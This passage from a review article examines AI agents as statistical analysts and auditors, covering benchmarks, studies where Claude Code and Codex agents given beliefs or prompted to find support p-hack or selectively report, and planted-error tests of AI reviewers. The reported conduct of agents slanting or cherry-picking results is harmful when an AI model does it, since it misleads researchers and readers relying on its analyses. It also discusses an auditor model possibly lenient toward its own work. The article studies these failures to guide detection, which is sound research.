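Random guessing would give the right decision half the time, so GPT-5.4's 58.3% on hard tasks is poor. DeepSeek could score below half because unreadable answers count as wrong. The gap between the columns suggests that many right decisions came from analyses quite different from the reference analysis.

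Miao and colleagues made Fisher-R1 by training two small open models on simulated tasks, with a reward that depended mainly on how close the p-value came to the answer key. They then reviewed one run of the 7-billion-parameter version on each of the 425 tasks, of which it failed 213. Wrong model or design specifications accounted for 78 failures, and poor handling of damaged data for 65. They found no case in which the model miscalculated the p-value for the data and method it had chosen, so recomputing p-values, the mechanical check with the longest record, would apparently have caught none of these errors.

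*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave models a narrower choice of methods. It has 404 questions with known answers across 18 topics, and for 198 of them the model has to analyse data using a toolkit of 35 ready-made functions. GPT-5.1 scored 68.6% over all 404, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.3%. Zhu and colleagues also examined 38 data questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right. In 19, DeepSeek-V3 called the wrong function or failed to call one it needed. In one type of mistake, a model ran an outlier search when the question required a test of whether two groups had equal variance. Another 10 failures were mostly formatting and parameter errors, and in the remaining 9 DeepSeek-V3 misread correct output.

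Zhu and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the models differ mainly in statistical ability. When DeepSeek-V3 was run with CrewAI, a different program for organising the model's steps, its score on the 198 data questions rose from 53.5% to 85.4%, eliminating about two thirds of its failures. Many of those failures must have come from how the software let the model work. Zhu and colleagues partly concede this when they say that the rigid baseline may have held the model back.

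Better documentation also improves accuracy. *DARE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for R that matches a request and the features of the data to a library of 8,191 statistical functions, then gives the agent the instructions for the three best matches. Ten models each attempted 100 tasks with and without the tool, and average accuracy rose from 31.8% to 62.2%. Even with the tool, 378 of the 1,000 runs gave a wrong answer or none.

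In one task, the user asked for "regulatory scores" for a genomic dataset, which a specialised R function calculates. An agent without the documentation instead took the logarithm of the ratio of two counts and reported −0.348, when the correct value was −0.2185. The code ran without errors and a log ratio was plausible, so only someone who knew the requested method would recognise the mistake. On another task, all ten models had the right instructions but still set up the wrong version of the analysis.

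The tasks somewhat favour the search tool. Sun and colleagues made them from example scripts in the library that the tool searches, so the library always contained a suitable function. The score without the tool may also be too low, since some requests make sense only to someone who knows the R package behind them.

### Misjudging relationships and results

A wrong method often leads to a wrong conclusion about how variables are related. Miao and colleagues describe a task about whether the number of mutations in a tumour is associated with the share of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme points in the data but still ran an ordinary linear regression, and reported a highly significant association. A Spearman test, which uses only the order of the values and is therefore little affected by extreme points, showed no significant association. Under Shi and colleagues'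 scheme, this is a function error because the first mistake was the choice of method, although a reader would see it as a false claim about tumours.

GPT-5.4 identified the outliers but did not address them, much as the models in Zhang and Coston's study described a flaw but left it in the code. A model's working notes are therefore worth reading in an audit, since they may include a problem that is missing from the final report.

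Answer keys are less useful for finding errors in conclusions. In P-Bench, the conclusion is a yes or no at the .05 level, which follows almost automatically from the p-value. Miao and colleagues leave out corrections for multiple tests and judgments about whether an effect is large enough to matter. This format therefore does not test for overstated claims.

### Which errors shrink as models improve

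In SDABench, better models make fewer scope and variable errors, but function and relationship errors persist. The small and older Llama models often picked the wrong variables in more than 30% of the cases where that error was possible. Among the stronger models, which did this less, function errors dominated for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer function errors but more relationship errors. Shi and colleagues write in their summary that conclusion errors also persist, but they name only function and relationship errors when they compare the models.

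Labelling only the first error could explain part of this pattern. Suppose that a weak model picks the wrong variables in 40 of 100 tasks and a strong model in 10, and that both choose a wrong method 30% of the time. The weak model would have 18 function errors recorded (30% of the remaining 60) and the strong one 27 (30% of 90). The strong model would look worse at choosing methods, though the two are equally good at it. Shi and colleagues' rates avoid this problem only if they exclude answers with an earlier error.

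Scope errors are also easier to reduce when the question states what to estimate, as benchmark questions usually do. The 2% figure in Zhang and Coston's healthcare setting comes from models newer than any in SDABench.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 5.0% of SDABench's open-ended questions correctly, and 53.1% after training on other questions from the same set. The second score is close to that of GPT-5.4, which had no such training, so models probably lose some marks because they are unfamiliar with the kind of answer the benchmark expects.

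For an auditor, the share of finished analyses that are wrong matters more than the overall score, because a run that crashes produces no result to audit. By a rough calculation from Miao and colleagues' figures, training the 7-billion-parameter model greatly increased the number of analyses it finished but barely lowered the share that were wrong. Before training, the model failed 301 of 425 tasks, and 185 of those were operational failures, where the run itself broke down. That leaves 116 wrong results among 240 finished analyses, or 48%. After training, only 36 runs broke down, but 177 of the 389 finished analyses were wrong, or 46%.

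Sun and colleagues' search tool did better. Among runs that finished and gave the requested result, 61% of answers were wrong without the tool (490 of 808) and 35% were wrong with it (330 of 952). The number of runs that gave a wrong count, shape or selection was the same in both conditions, at 113.

With an error rate of 35% instead of the 5% in the earlier arithmetic, an auditor that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct results would be right in about 81% of its flags, up from 30%. It would still miss 66 of the 330 wrong answers. Everyday requests may well be easier than these tasks, so the 35% rate can't be assumed to apply to them.

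### Questions with more than one good answer

With a fixed answer key, any answer that differs from the key counts as wrong. Miao and colleagues show one of Fisher-R1's training tasks, in which 200 web requests go to two groups of servers and the user asks whether the response times differ. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, gives p = .018. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives p = .071, which leads to the wrong conclusion according to the key.

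The response times are heavily skewed, so the Mann–Whitney test is a good choice, but it doesn't directly compare averages. A company that pays for total server time cares about the average, and with 200 requests, Welch's test is a reasonable way to compare averages. Welch's test missed a real difference in this simulation, but a reasonable method will sometimes do that.

The answer key can also be wrong about whether a difference exists. It records the result of the chosen test on the simulated data, even when the simulation has no difference built in. In those cases, a test at the .05 level will still give a significant result about one time in twenty, and the model then earns a reward for repeating a false positive.

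Analysts must also choose how to handle damaged data. For outliers in the training data, Miao and colleagues' answer keys either trim the extreme values or use standard errors that tolerate them, and the two methods can give different p-values. In one P-Bench task about seriously ill patients, the dataset has 9,105 people, but the reference analysis uses 5,732 after filtering and handling missing values. An analyst who estimated the missing values instead would keep more patients and could reach a somewhat different result. Miao and colleagues accept that several procedures can be defensible, so they left the choice of method out of the reward. But the reward depends on closeness to one p-value, so training still pushes the model toward the reference analysis.

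Even multiple-choice questions can count a defensible answer as wrong. To make memorised answers less useful, Zhu and colleagues altered questions that two models had both answered correctly. One question asks for a robust way to analyse revenue per user when a few customers spend far more than the rest. One of the wrong options they added is to compare averages after capping the top and bottom 5% of values, a method many statisticians would use.

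So a low score on the stricter P-Bench measure reflects both mistakes and reasonable alternative analyses, in unknown proportions. Unlike a single answer key, having many analysts work on the same data shows how much defensible choices alone can change a result.

Models can also be tested without an answer key. Zhu and colleagues did this with 30 open-ended tasks from modelling competitions, where DeepSeek-V3 wrote full reports under two agent frameworks and Gemini 3 Pro graded them. Gemini gave the better framework's reports an average of 61.9 out of 100, and human raters gave them 61.2. Despite the close averages, there was a good deal of disagreement about individual reports. For practicality, Gemini's average was 91 and the human average was 87, but the agreement statistic, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.09. This statistic pools Gemini with the human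 raters, so the humans may have disagreed with each other as much as with Gemini.

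## The same data analysed many times by AI agents

An analysis can contain no mistakes and still mislead, because its result depends on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently. Suppose the invented sleep study has three memory tests, and the analyst can choose any one as the outcome, keep or drop people who missed a session, and adjust for age or not. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 complete sets of analysis choices, called specifications. If one of them gives p = .036 and the paper reports only that one, readers never see the other eleven results. The code still reproduces the number, statcheck finds no inconsistency, and a reviewer has no reason to object to the method.

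P-hacking means trying specifications until one gives a significant result, then reporting that one. An analyst can do this in good faith, adjusting the method after each disappointing result and believing that every change improved it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's intelligence, which includes choosing suitable methods, from its integrity, which includes avoiding p-hacking and motivated reasoning. Benchmarks with an answer key mostly test intelligence, but integrity is the more pressing concern when an agent can fit a hundred models in 15 minutes.

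### The chance of at least one false result

If there is no real effect, the chance that m independent tests at the .05 level all come out non-significant is 0.95^m, so the chance of at least one false "significant" result is 1 − 0.95^m. This chance is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and more than 99% for 100.

Results from different specifications tried on the same data are not independent. All twelve versions of the sleep study use the same thirty people, so if the programme group happened to contain people with better memories, most versions will show that difference. The table gives the chance of at least one false result if every pair of tests is equally correlated.

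| Correlation between tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 16% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 5% |

Small changes to one analysis produce correlated results, so they help a p-hacker little, while switching to a different outcome helps much more. Correlation also makes agreement less reassuring, because twelve specifications that all point the same way may all reflect the same chance pattern in one sample.

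In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asking for interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant finding, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month (p = .019). A dataset with ten variables would have 45 pairs. If none of them were related and the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be .019 or lower 58% of the time.

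*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) distinguishes a test's nominal false-positive rate (here 5%) from its effective rate, which can be much higher after a search through many analyses. The effective rate helps determine what share of significant findings are true, by the same arithmetic that gives an auditor's precision.

Suppose 10% of tested hypotheses are true and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power). If the false-positive rate is 5%, then 64% of significant findings are true. If analysts instead report the best of ten independent tests, the effective false-positive rate is 40%. Even if such a search never missed a real effect, only 22% of significant findings would be true.

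### Agents with opposing beliefs

Researchers first measured the effect of defensible choices by giving many human teams the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) treats one such project as a landmark. In it, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Projects like this are rare because they take months or years to organise.

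Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used agents instead. They picked four disputed questions about the effects of immigration on attitudes to the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 copies of Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Each of the 160 agents ran ten rounds of ten specifications, saw the results after every round, and then chose one of its 100 specifications as its finding. They prompted the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not request a particular result.

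On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned toward the belief they had been assigned. On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with 42 human teams of known stance that had analysed the same surveys. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration human teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' averages differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the human gap. When Miao, Pritchard and Zou shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that no real link remained, the two groups of agents still differed by 0.008.

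In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they chose new specifications in light of earlier ones, and diverged further when they chose which one to report. At one point, two agents saw almost the same small negative estimate from a simple regression and interpreted it differently, each in a way that would look reasonable in a paper. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls for them.

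Agents also differed in how they measured immigration. Specifications that used the share of immigrants already living in a country strongly tended to produce negative estimates, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to produce positive ones. Pro-immigration agents used flows more often.

GPT-5.4 reviewed the 160 analyses after another agent had repaired any faulty inference, and found no major errors in 137 (86%). Miao, Pritchard and Zou also had three people with doctoral-level training in statistics review each analysis in a sample of 40, and a majority of the three passed 31 of them (78%). Both GPT-5.4 and the human reviewers judged a summary of each specification, about as detailed as a published paper's, so they could have missed mistakes in the code.

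The verdicts on individual analyses are much less reliable than one would expect from those totals. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, which is about the rate expected if two reviewers passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random. On the statistic Miao, Pritchard and Zou prefer, which is less sensitive to high pass rates, agreement was a moderate 0.52. The human reviewers did not agree much with each other either. It seems fair to conclude that a competent reviewer can pass analyses with opposite findings, but not that 86% of the analyses were sound.

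### Agents told to find support

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents five versions of a prompt, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged p-hacking. They ran four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, a total of 4,946 times on three datasets: the red-card data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys with a question about television news. They fixed the quantity to estimate in advance, so all agents analysing the same dataset were answering the same question.

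Between those extremes, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points for the television data and by 66 for the programming trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

An auditor model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run and rejected about a third of them. It rejected 23% of runs under the neutral prompt and 57% under the one that encouraged p-hacking. Removing the rejected runs reduced the difference in results between prompts but did not eliminate it. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected 18% of its own runs, the lowest rate of the four, compared with 48% of Qwen3 Coder's. The rejection rates alone are not enough to tell whether its analyses were better or it was lenient toward work that resembled its own.

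In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the immigration data with newer models. They ran each prompt 20 times on Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. In one prompt, they told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

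| | Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | Average share of a run's estimates that were significantly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary prompt | 2 of 20 | 18.7% |
| Claude Code, told to find support | 18 of 20 | 26.0% |
| Codex, ordinary prompt | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Codex, told to find support | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

Claude Code's written verdicts reversed while its estimates moved only a little, and Codex barely responded. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation. However, the right-hand column covers every model an agent fitted, and the instruction was about which results to select. An agent could fit the same fifty regressions under both prompts and write up the three that suit the hypothesis. Selective reporting would therefore produce the same pattern as loose interpretation.

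The researchers attribute most of the reversal to missing decision rules. Some of Claude Code's plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and significant. Eleven plans had such a rule under the ordinary prompt and eight under the slanted prompt. Of the twelve slanted runs without a rule, at least ten concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

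But the runs with a rule in the plan changed even more. Of the 20 slanted runs, 18 declared support, so at least six of the eight with a rule did, compared with none of the eleven with a rule under the ordinary prompt. A rule in the plan therefore gave little protection. In one run, the agent saw the results and then settled on a rule that counted how many estimates pointed in the expected direction (16 of 18), whether or not they were significant.

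Miao, Pritchard and Zou summarise *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) as finding that explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates, while neutral or merely slanted wording shifted the estimates only modestly. This agrees well with the results of Bertran and colleagues. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites the same paper, along with one by another group, for the claim that AI research systems often p-hack without human direction, but the summary by Miao, Pritchard and Zou gives that claim little support.

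The studies disagree about whether giving an agent a belief is enough on its own to change its results. Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that opened by telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 in standardised units for both agents, so it didn't move toward the belief. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could be due to chance.

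Part of the explanation is probably how strongly each study prompted its agents to adopt a belief. Miao, Pritchard and Zou described the belief in a full paragraph of the prompt, told the agent that it approached its analysis from that perspective, and reminded it of the perspective at the start of every round. They never asked for a particular result, but they did much more than state a belief.

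The two studies also measured different things. Miao, Pritchard and Zou compared the single finding that each agent chose, where any selection would be most visible, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything the agents fitted. This can't fully explain the different results, because the agents in the first study had already diverged before choosing. The studies also used different models, and 20 runs per prompt could have been too few for the second study to detect a small effect.

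### When a model labels the data

A search can also happen before the statistical analysis begins. Researchers increasingly use a language model to label texts, for example to mark which of a thousand reviews are hostile, and then run tests on the labels. The choice of model and prompt can systematically bias the conclusions drawn from the labels, according to Bertran and colleagues' summary of *Large language model hacking*, in which Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) named the problem.

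Thomas and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 reviews of scientific papers. The reviews dated from 2020, before language models were widely available, so presumably people wrote all of them. The table shows how many of the 100 reviews some of the models labelled as AI-generated under three prompts.

| Model | One review at a time | Ten reviews at once | Prompt hinting that polished wording suggests AI |
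|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 Chat | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wanted to report that AI wrote 13% of the reviews could get that figure by having Sonnet 4.6 label them in batches of ten, which looks like an innocent way to save money. A reader who reran the published prompt on the same model would probably get a similar figure, which would make the false result look more reliable. The statistical test that follows can't reveal the problem because it assumes the labels are correct.

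Some statistical methods combine the model's labels with a smaller set of human labels, much like the correction for an auditor's error rates. These methods can remove the bias, but Thomas and colleagues, citing Baumann's group, note that they also miss more real effects.

### Reporting the whole spread

Because a single specification can mislead, a specification curve shows many, lining up their estimates from lowest to highest and marking the choices behind each one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou built one for immigration and welfare from every specification their agents had tried, and added a third group of agents with no assigned belief. Of more than 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed review, and 71% of those gave a negative estimate.

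The middle 95% of Z-values, which are estimates divided by their standard errors, ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Values beyond about ±2 are significant, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates themselves spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval, so an ordinary confidence interval left out most of the uncertainty.

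Their m-value turns the curve into a check on a single reported result:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

An m-value is like a p-value, except that the analysis varies while the data stay the same. One human team reported Z = −12.2, which has an extremely small p-value. Only about 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a value that low, so its m-value was .03. Miao, Pritchard and Zou call the procedure of sampling specifications with agents "Agentic Bootstrap". Building the set of specifications for the immigration question cost about $100.

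If human teams had reported specifications drawn at random from this set, 5% would have m-values below .05. Of 897 human specifications, 13.5% did. Among statistically significant specifications, 40% of the human ones did, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao, Pritchard and Zou consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

That may be right, but human teams' results could also fall in the tails because the teams use methods that agents seldom choose. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model the agents never produced. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code usually put the stock and the flow of immigrants into the same regression for its main analysis, which none of the 342 human models in their sample did. The set of specifications also depends on the AI model and the beliefs that the researcher assigns, although a version built with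 Codex matched 93% of the classifications below .05.

A more basic limitation is that the m-value measures how unusual an analysis is, and an unusual analysis can be the right one. Suppose 95 of 100 specifications ignore differences between countries that distort the result, and five account for them. The five could have low m-values, while the other 95 would look typical. A high m-value also can't rule out a flaw that every specification shares, such as a badly worded survey question.

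The person compiling the spread of results can also influence it. Thomas and colleagues object that researchers can be selective about which robustness checks they run and report. A p-hacker who has to publish forty specifications can look for forty that agree. Bertran and colleagues would require researchers to disclose their exact prompts as well as the curve, which would expose a slanted instruction if the researcher reports it honestly.

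### Repeated runs and full logs

Running the same agent again is cheaper than mapping every specification. In the study by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, each run cost about $1.68 and took about 15 minutes, so twenty runs would cost less than $35. If half of the runs support the hypothesis and half don't, researchers should not publish just one of them.

Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because the runs share a model and its tendencies. Alizadeh and colleagues scored the overlap in choices between pairs of fitted models from 0 to 1. The median was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for human teams, so twenty Codex runs count as fewer than twenty independent analyses. Runs also share any fluke in the data, as well as their prompt. Eighteen of 20 Claude Code runs agreed when prompted to.

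Logs offer better evidence of a search through specifications, because an agent can record every model it fits. The auditor that Bertran and colleagues used read whole transcripts, including discarded attempts, so it could reject runs in which the agent had searched this way. A reviewer who has only the final report can't see those attempts. But a log covers only one run. A researcher who runs the agent twenty times and submits only the best run has p-hacked, even if the log of that run is complete and accurate, and the log won't reveal the other nineteen.

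### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers who preregister a study publish their analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't fit the plan to the results. This doesn't work when the data come from a language model that has already been released, because researchers can try many prompts in private and then register the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues propose preregistering the study for a model that hasn't been released yet. Researchers choose the prompt, settings and analysis using current models, register them with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the study on the first qualifying model to be released. In their sample of releases, the median wait would have been about ten days.

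Thomas and colleagues tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. In one task, models labelled human-written reviews, and a combination counted as a "hack" if the model labelled at least 3% of them as AI-generated. In the other, models read pairs of food diaries and judged which of two days had fewer calories. The second day was lower in half the pairs, and a combination counted as a hack if the model chose that day at least 53% of the time. The hack disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers then registered their own experiment, and six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying release.

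The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about three times in ten. In the published results, 24% of all valid combinations reached 53%, and 27% of the hacks carried over to the next model. A combination that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again, which suggests that many of these hacks worked by chance. A new set of diaries might have removed them just as effectively as a new model. Only two combinations reached 59%, the threshold for significance in a one-sided test on 100 pairs.

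The review task is more informative because 26% of its hacks carried over, while only 12% of all combinations counted as hacks. Some quirks do persist. For example, sending ten reviews at once produced a hack on three successive releases (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

Someone could cheat by registering many combinations in secret and publishing whichever survives. If each combination independently has a 27% chance of surviving, at least one of ten would survive 96% of the time. Thomas and colleagues reply that all preregistration has this weakness, and that registries counter it by blocking near-duplicates or by making every registration public after a while. They also reject the simpler option of waiting for a better model without registering anything, because four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked by at least one combination.

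The method works only where the model generates the data. In the sleep study, the memory scores are already in the file, so an agent can find the one significant specification among twelve and then register it. The next model to run that code will get p = .036 again, so testing the result requires new participants.

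## Experiments that plant errors in papers

To measure how many errors an auditor misses, researchers need papers with known errors, and the quickest way to get them is to plant the errors themselves. They change a passage in a finished paper, record the change, and ask an auditor model to review the altered paper. A person or a judge model then checks whether the review mentions the change. The share of planted errors that the reviews mention is the auditor's recall. To count false flags, the researchers repeat the review on a clean copy, which is the same paper without planted errors.

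A researcher might change the number of people who took the memory test from thirty to sixty in the abstract of the invented sleep study, but leave the method section unchanged. An auditor that points out the conflict between the two sections has found the error. It is harder to score a review that calls the sample "small and poorly described". A lenient judge might accept it, although the auditor could have written the same sentence about the clean copy.

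### How planted errors differ from real ones

An edit to a finished paper usually leaves the correct information somewhere else in the text. In the sleep study, the method section still gives thirty people and the test still has 28 degrees of freedom, so a reader can find the error by comparing passages. Authors' own mistakes are often carried through the whole paper. For example, an analyst who counts fifteen people tested twice as thirty people will report 28 degrees of freedom everywhere. To plant that error, a researcher would have to rerun the analysis with the wrong test and update every number that depends on it. Studies that only edit the text mostly measure how well a model notices contradictions, and they probably overstate how many mistakes it would catch when those mistakes are carried through the whole analysis.

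Other planted errors lower an auditor's measured recall even though the auditor has arguably done nothing wrong by missing them. Zubeldia and colleagues published examples of the errors they planted in 30 recent preprints. In one paper, they deleted "Schechter-like" from a mention of a "Schechter-like parametric model" taken from earlier work, which left the sentence vaguer but still true. In another, they changed a table's count of galaxies from 47,279 to 47,269. The abstract gives the whole sample as about 290,000, so nobody could notice the missing ten unless the paper prints an exact total elsewhere.

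For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Emad Alharbi of the University of Tabuk planted errors in papers but left the contradicting evidence in each one, and checked that a reviewer could detect every error.

Papers can also contain errors that nobody planted. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used only papers accepted by a major machine-learning conference, because a model that reported a genuine serious mistake instead of the planted one would get no credit. Acceptance is a weak guarantee against errors, since Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 mistakes in 60 published AI papers.

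### Twelve reviewers and 357 errors

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics preprints from 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from 15 July 2026. All were at most 20 pages long and newer than the training data of the models being tested. A language model proposed each error as an edit to a preprint's source file, and a program rejected edits that changed nothing, altered a reference or stopped the file from compiling.

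They made three altered copies of each paper, with four errors in each copy, one of each type. Across the three copies, every type appeared once at each of three severities: subtle, clear and blatant. That makes 12 errors per paper, or 360 in all, but one astrophysics paper had too few equations for its three mathematical errors. These are some of the edits in the astrophysics papers:

| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
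|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A constant is 370 in one section and 360 elsewhere | The abstract gives 140 galaxies and the body gives 14 |
| Mathematics | A minor term in a formula changes sign | 1/√(1 − v²) replaces 1/(1 − v²) |
| Citations | A result of 14.3% from a cited paper becomes 16.5% | An upper limit from a cited paper becomes a lower limit |
| General issues | "Effect" becomes "affect" | The abstract says that computing costs grow steeply, and the body says they grow only mildly |

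The numerical errors are the closest to those a statistical auditor would look for. One paper claimed a speed-up of about 200 times, from 13 hours to 4 minutes, and Zubeldia and colleagues changed the 4 to a 6. Dividing 13 hours by 200 gives 3.9 minutes, so a reader could catch the error with a calculator. None of their 33 kinds of planted error is a p-value that disagrees with its test statistic or a statistical test that doesn't suit the data. High scores on this benchmark are therefore little evidence that a model would catch the errors that analyst models make most often.

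Six of the twelve reviewer systems used a single model (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro) with either a short or a long prompt. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions. Two more systems ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, one with each kind of prompt, and could also run code and download cited papers. Another was Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, which combines several models with conventional software. The other three were publicly available reviewers. The table gives the share of planted errors that each system found.

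| Reviewer | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning | Numerical errors, astrophysics | Numerical errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 79.5% | 91.1% |
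| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | not run | 53.3% | not run |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
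| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 4.4% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found five to six times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a gap of 49 percentage points on astrophysics papers and 53 on machine learning papers. Most of the gap came from errors in mathematics and numbers.

Some of it may come from different ideas of what belongs in a referee's report. Journal referees seldom list typos or check that a constant has the same value in two sections, and the short prompt didn't ask for either. With the long prompt, the share of numerical errors that Gemini found rose to 57.8% in both fields, so it could find many errors that it had left out of its ordinary reviews.

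More severe errors were easier for nearly every system to find. Skepthical and the long-prompt versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

### What the prompt and the tools changed

The long prompt helped the weaker models most. It raised Gemini's total by 25 points on astrophysics and 40 on machine learning, and Claude's by 17 and 28. GPT-5.5 gained 1 point on astrophysics and 17 on machine learning.

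These gains are probably larger than an auditor would see on ordinary papers, because the long prompt consists of Skepthical's instructions, which closely match the planted errors. For example, the instructions include looking for evidence that the text mentions but the paper never presents, and mentions of missing evidence were one of the 33 kinds of planted error. Skepthical's numerical checks cover totals in table rows, percentages that should add up to 100 and constants that should stay the same, and the planted errors include mistakes in all three. Zubeldia and colleagues froze Skepthical the day before the astrophysics papers appeared, so they didn't tune it to the results, but the same people wrote the instructions and chose the errors.

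A much longer prompt wasn't clearly better than a moderate one. With a concise version of the same instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning. Skepthical beat this single model by 1.7 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.6 in machine learning, differences that could easily be due to chance.

Tools made little difference unless the prompt led the model to use them. With the short prompt, Claude Code found somewhat fewer errors than the same model without tools, and in the astrophysics runs it only read each paper and replied. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of the numerical errors, compared with 79.1% for the model without tools. On the machine learning papers, which had fewer equations and numbers to check, tools had no clear effect.

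Claude Code could have downloaded cited papers in the astrophysics runs but never did. Skepthical, which always tries to retrieve the papers behind a selection of key claims, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, three of the long-prompt reviewers found 58% to 60% of the citation errors, more than Skepthical's 53.3%.

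Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine-learning literature well enough to spot many false citations from memory. That seems plausible, but the machine-learning errors may simply have been easier to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the astrophysics errors. By the researchers' count, general knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics.

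Skepthical uses a more elaborate procedure to check numbers. Two models from different companies each list the numerical statements in the paper, with an exact quotation for each. A program keeps the statements on which both lists agree. A third model reads each quotation, without seeing the number the first two extracted, and reports the number printed there. This step removes misread and invented figures. Fixed Python functions then do the arithmetic, and another model reads the whole paper for numerical problems the functions can't catch.

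The setup with Python functions found no more numerical errors than GPT-5.5 did with the long prompt and no tools, but flags from the functions are easier to check. Someone who doubts one can rerun the calculation, whereas they would have to work it out from scratch to check a flag from GPT-5.5 alone.

### False flags on the clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues pooled the flags that the systems built on leading models raised on the 30 clean copies. Only 3% of flags about general issues were clearly false, compared with 30% of flags about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Flags about mathematics made up half of all false flags in both fields.

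Most systems still had an overall false-flag share below 10%, because most of their flags were about general issues. Among the leading models, the highest shares were 11.5% to 22.7%, for the three single models with the long prompt on machine learning. An auditor that mostly comments on vague wording can therefore have a lower false-flag share than one that checks the equations, even if it is no better at either task.

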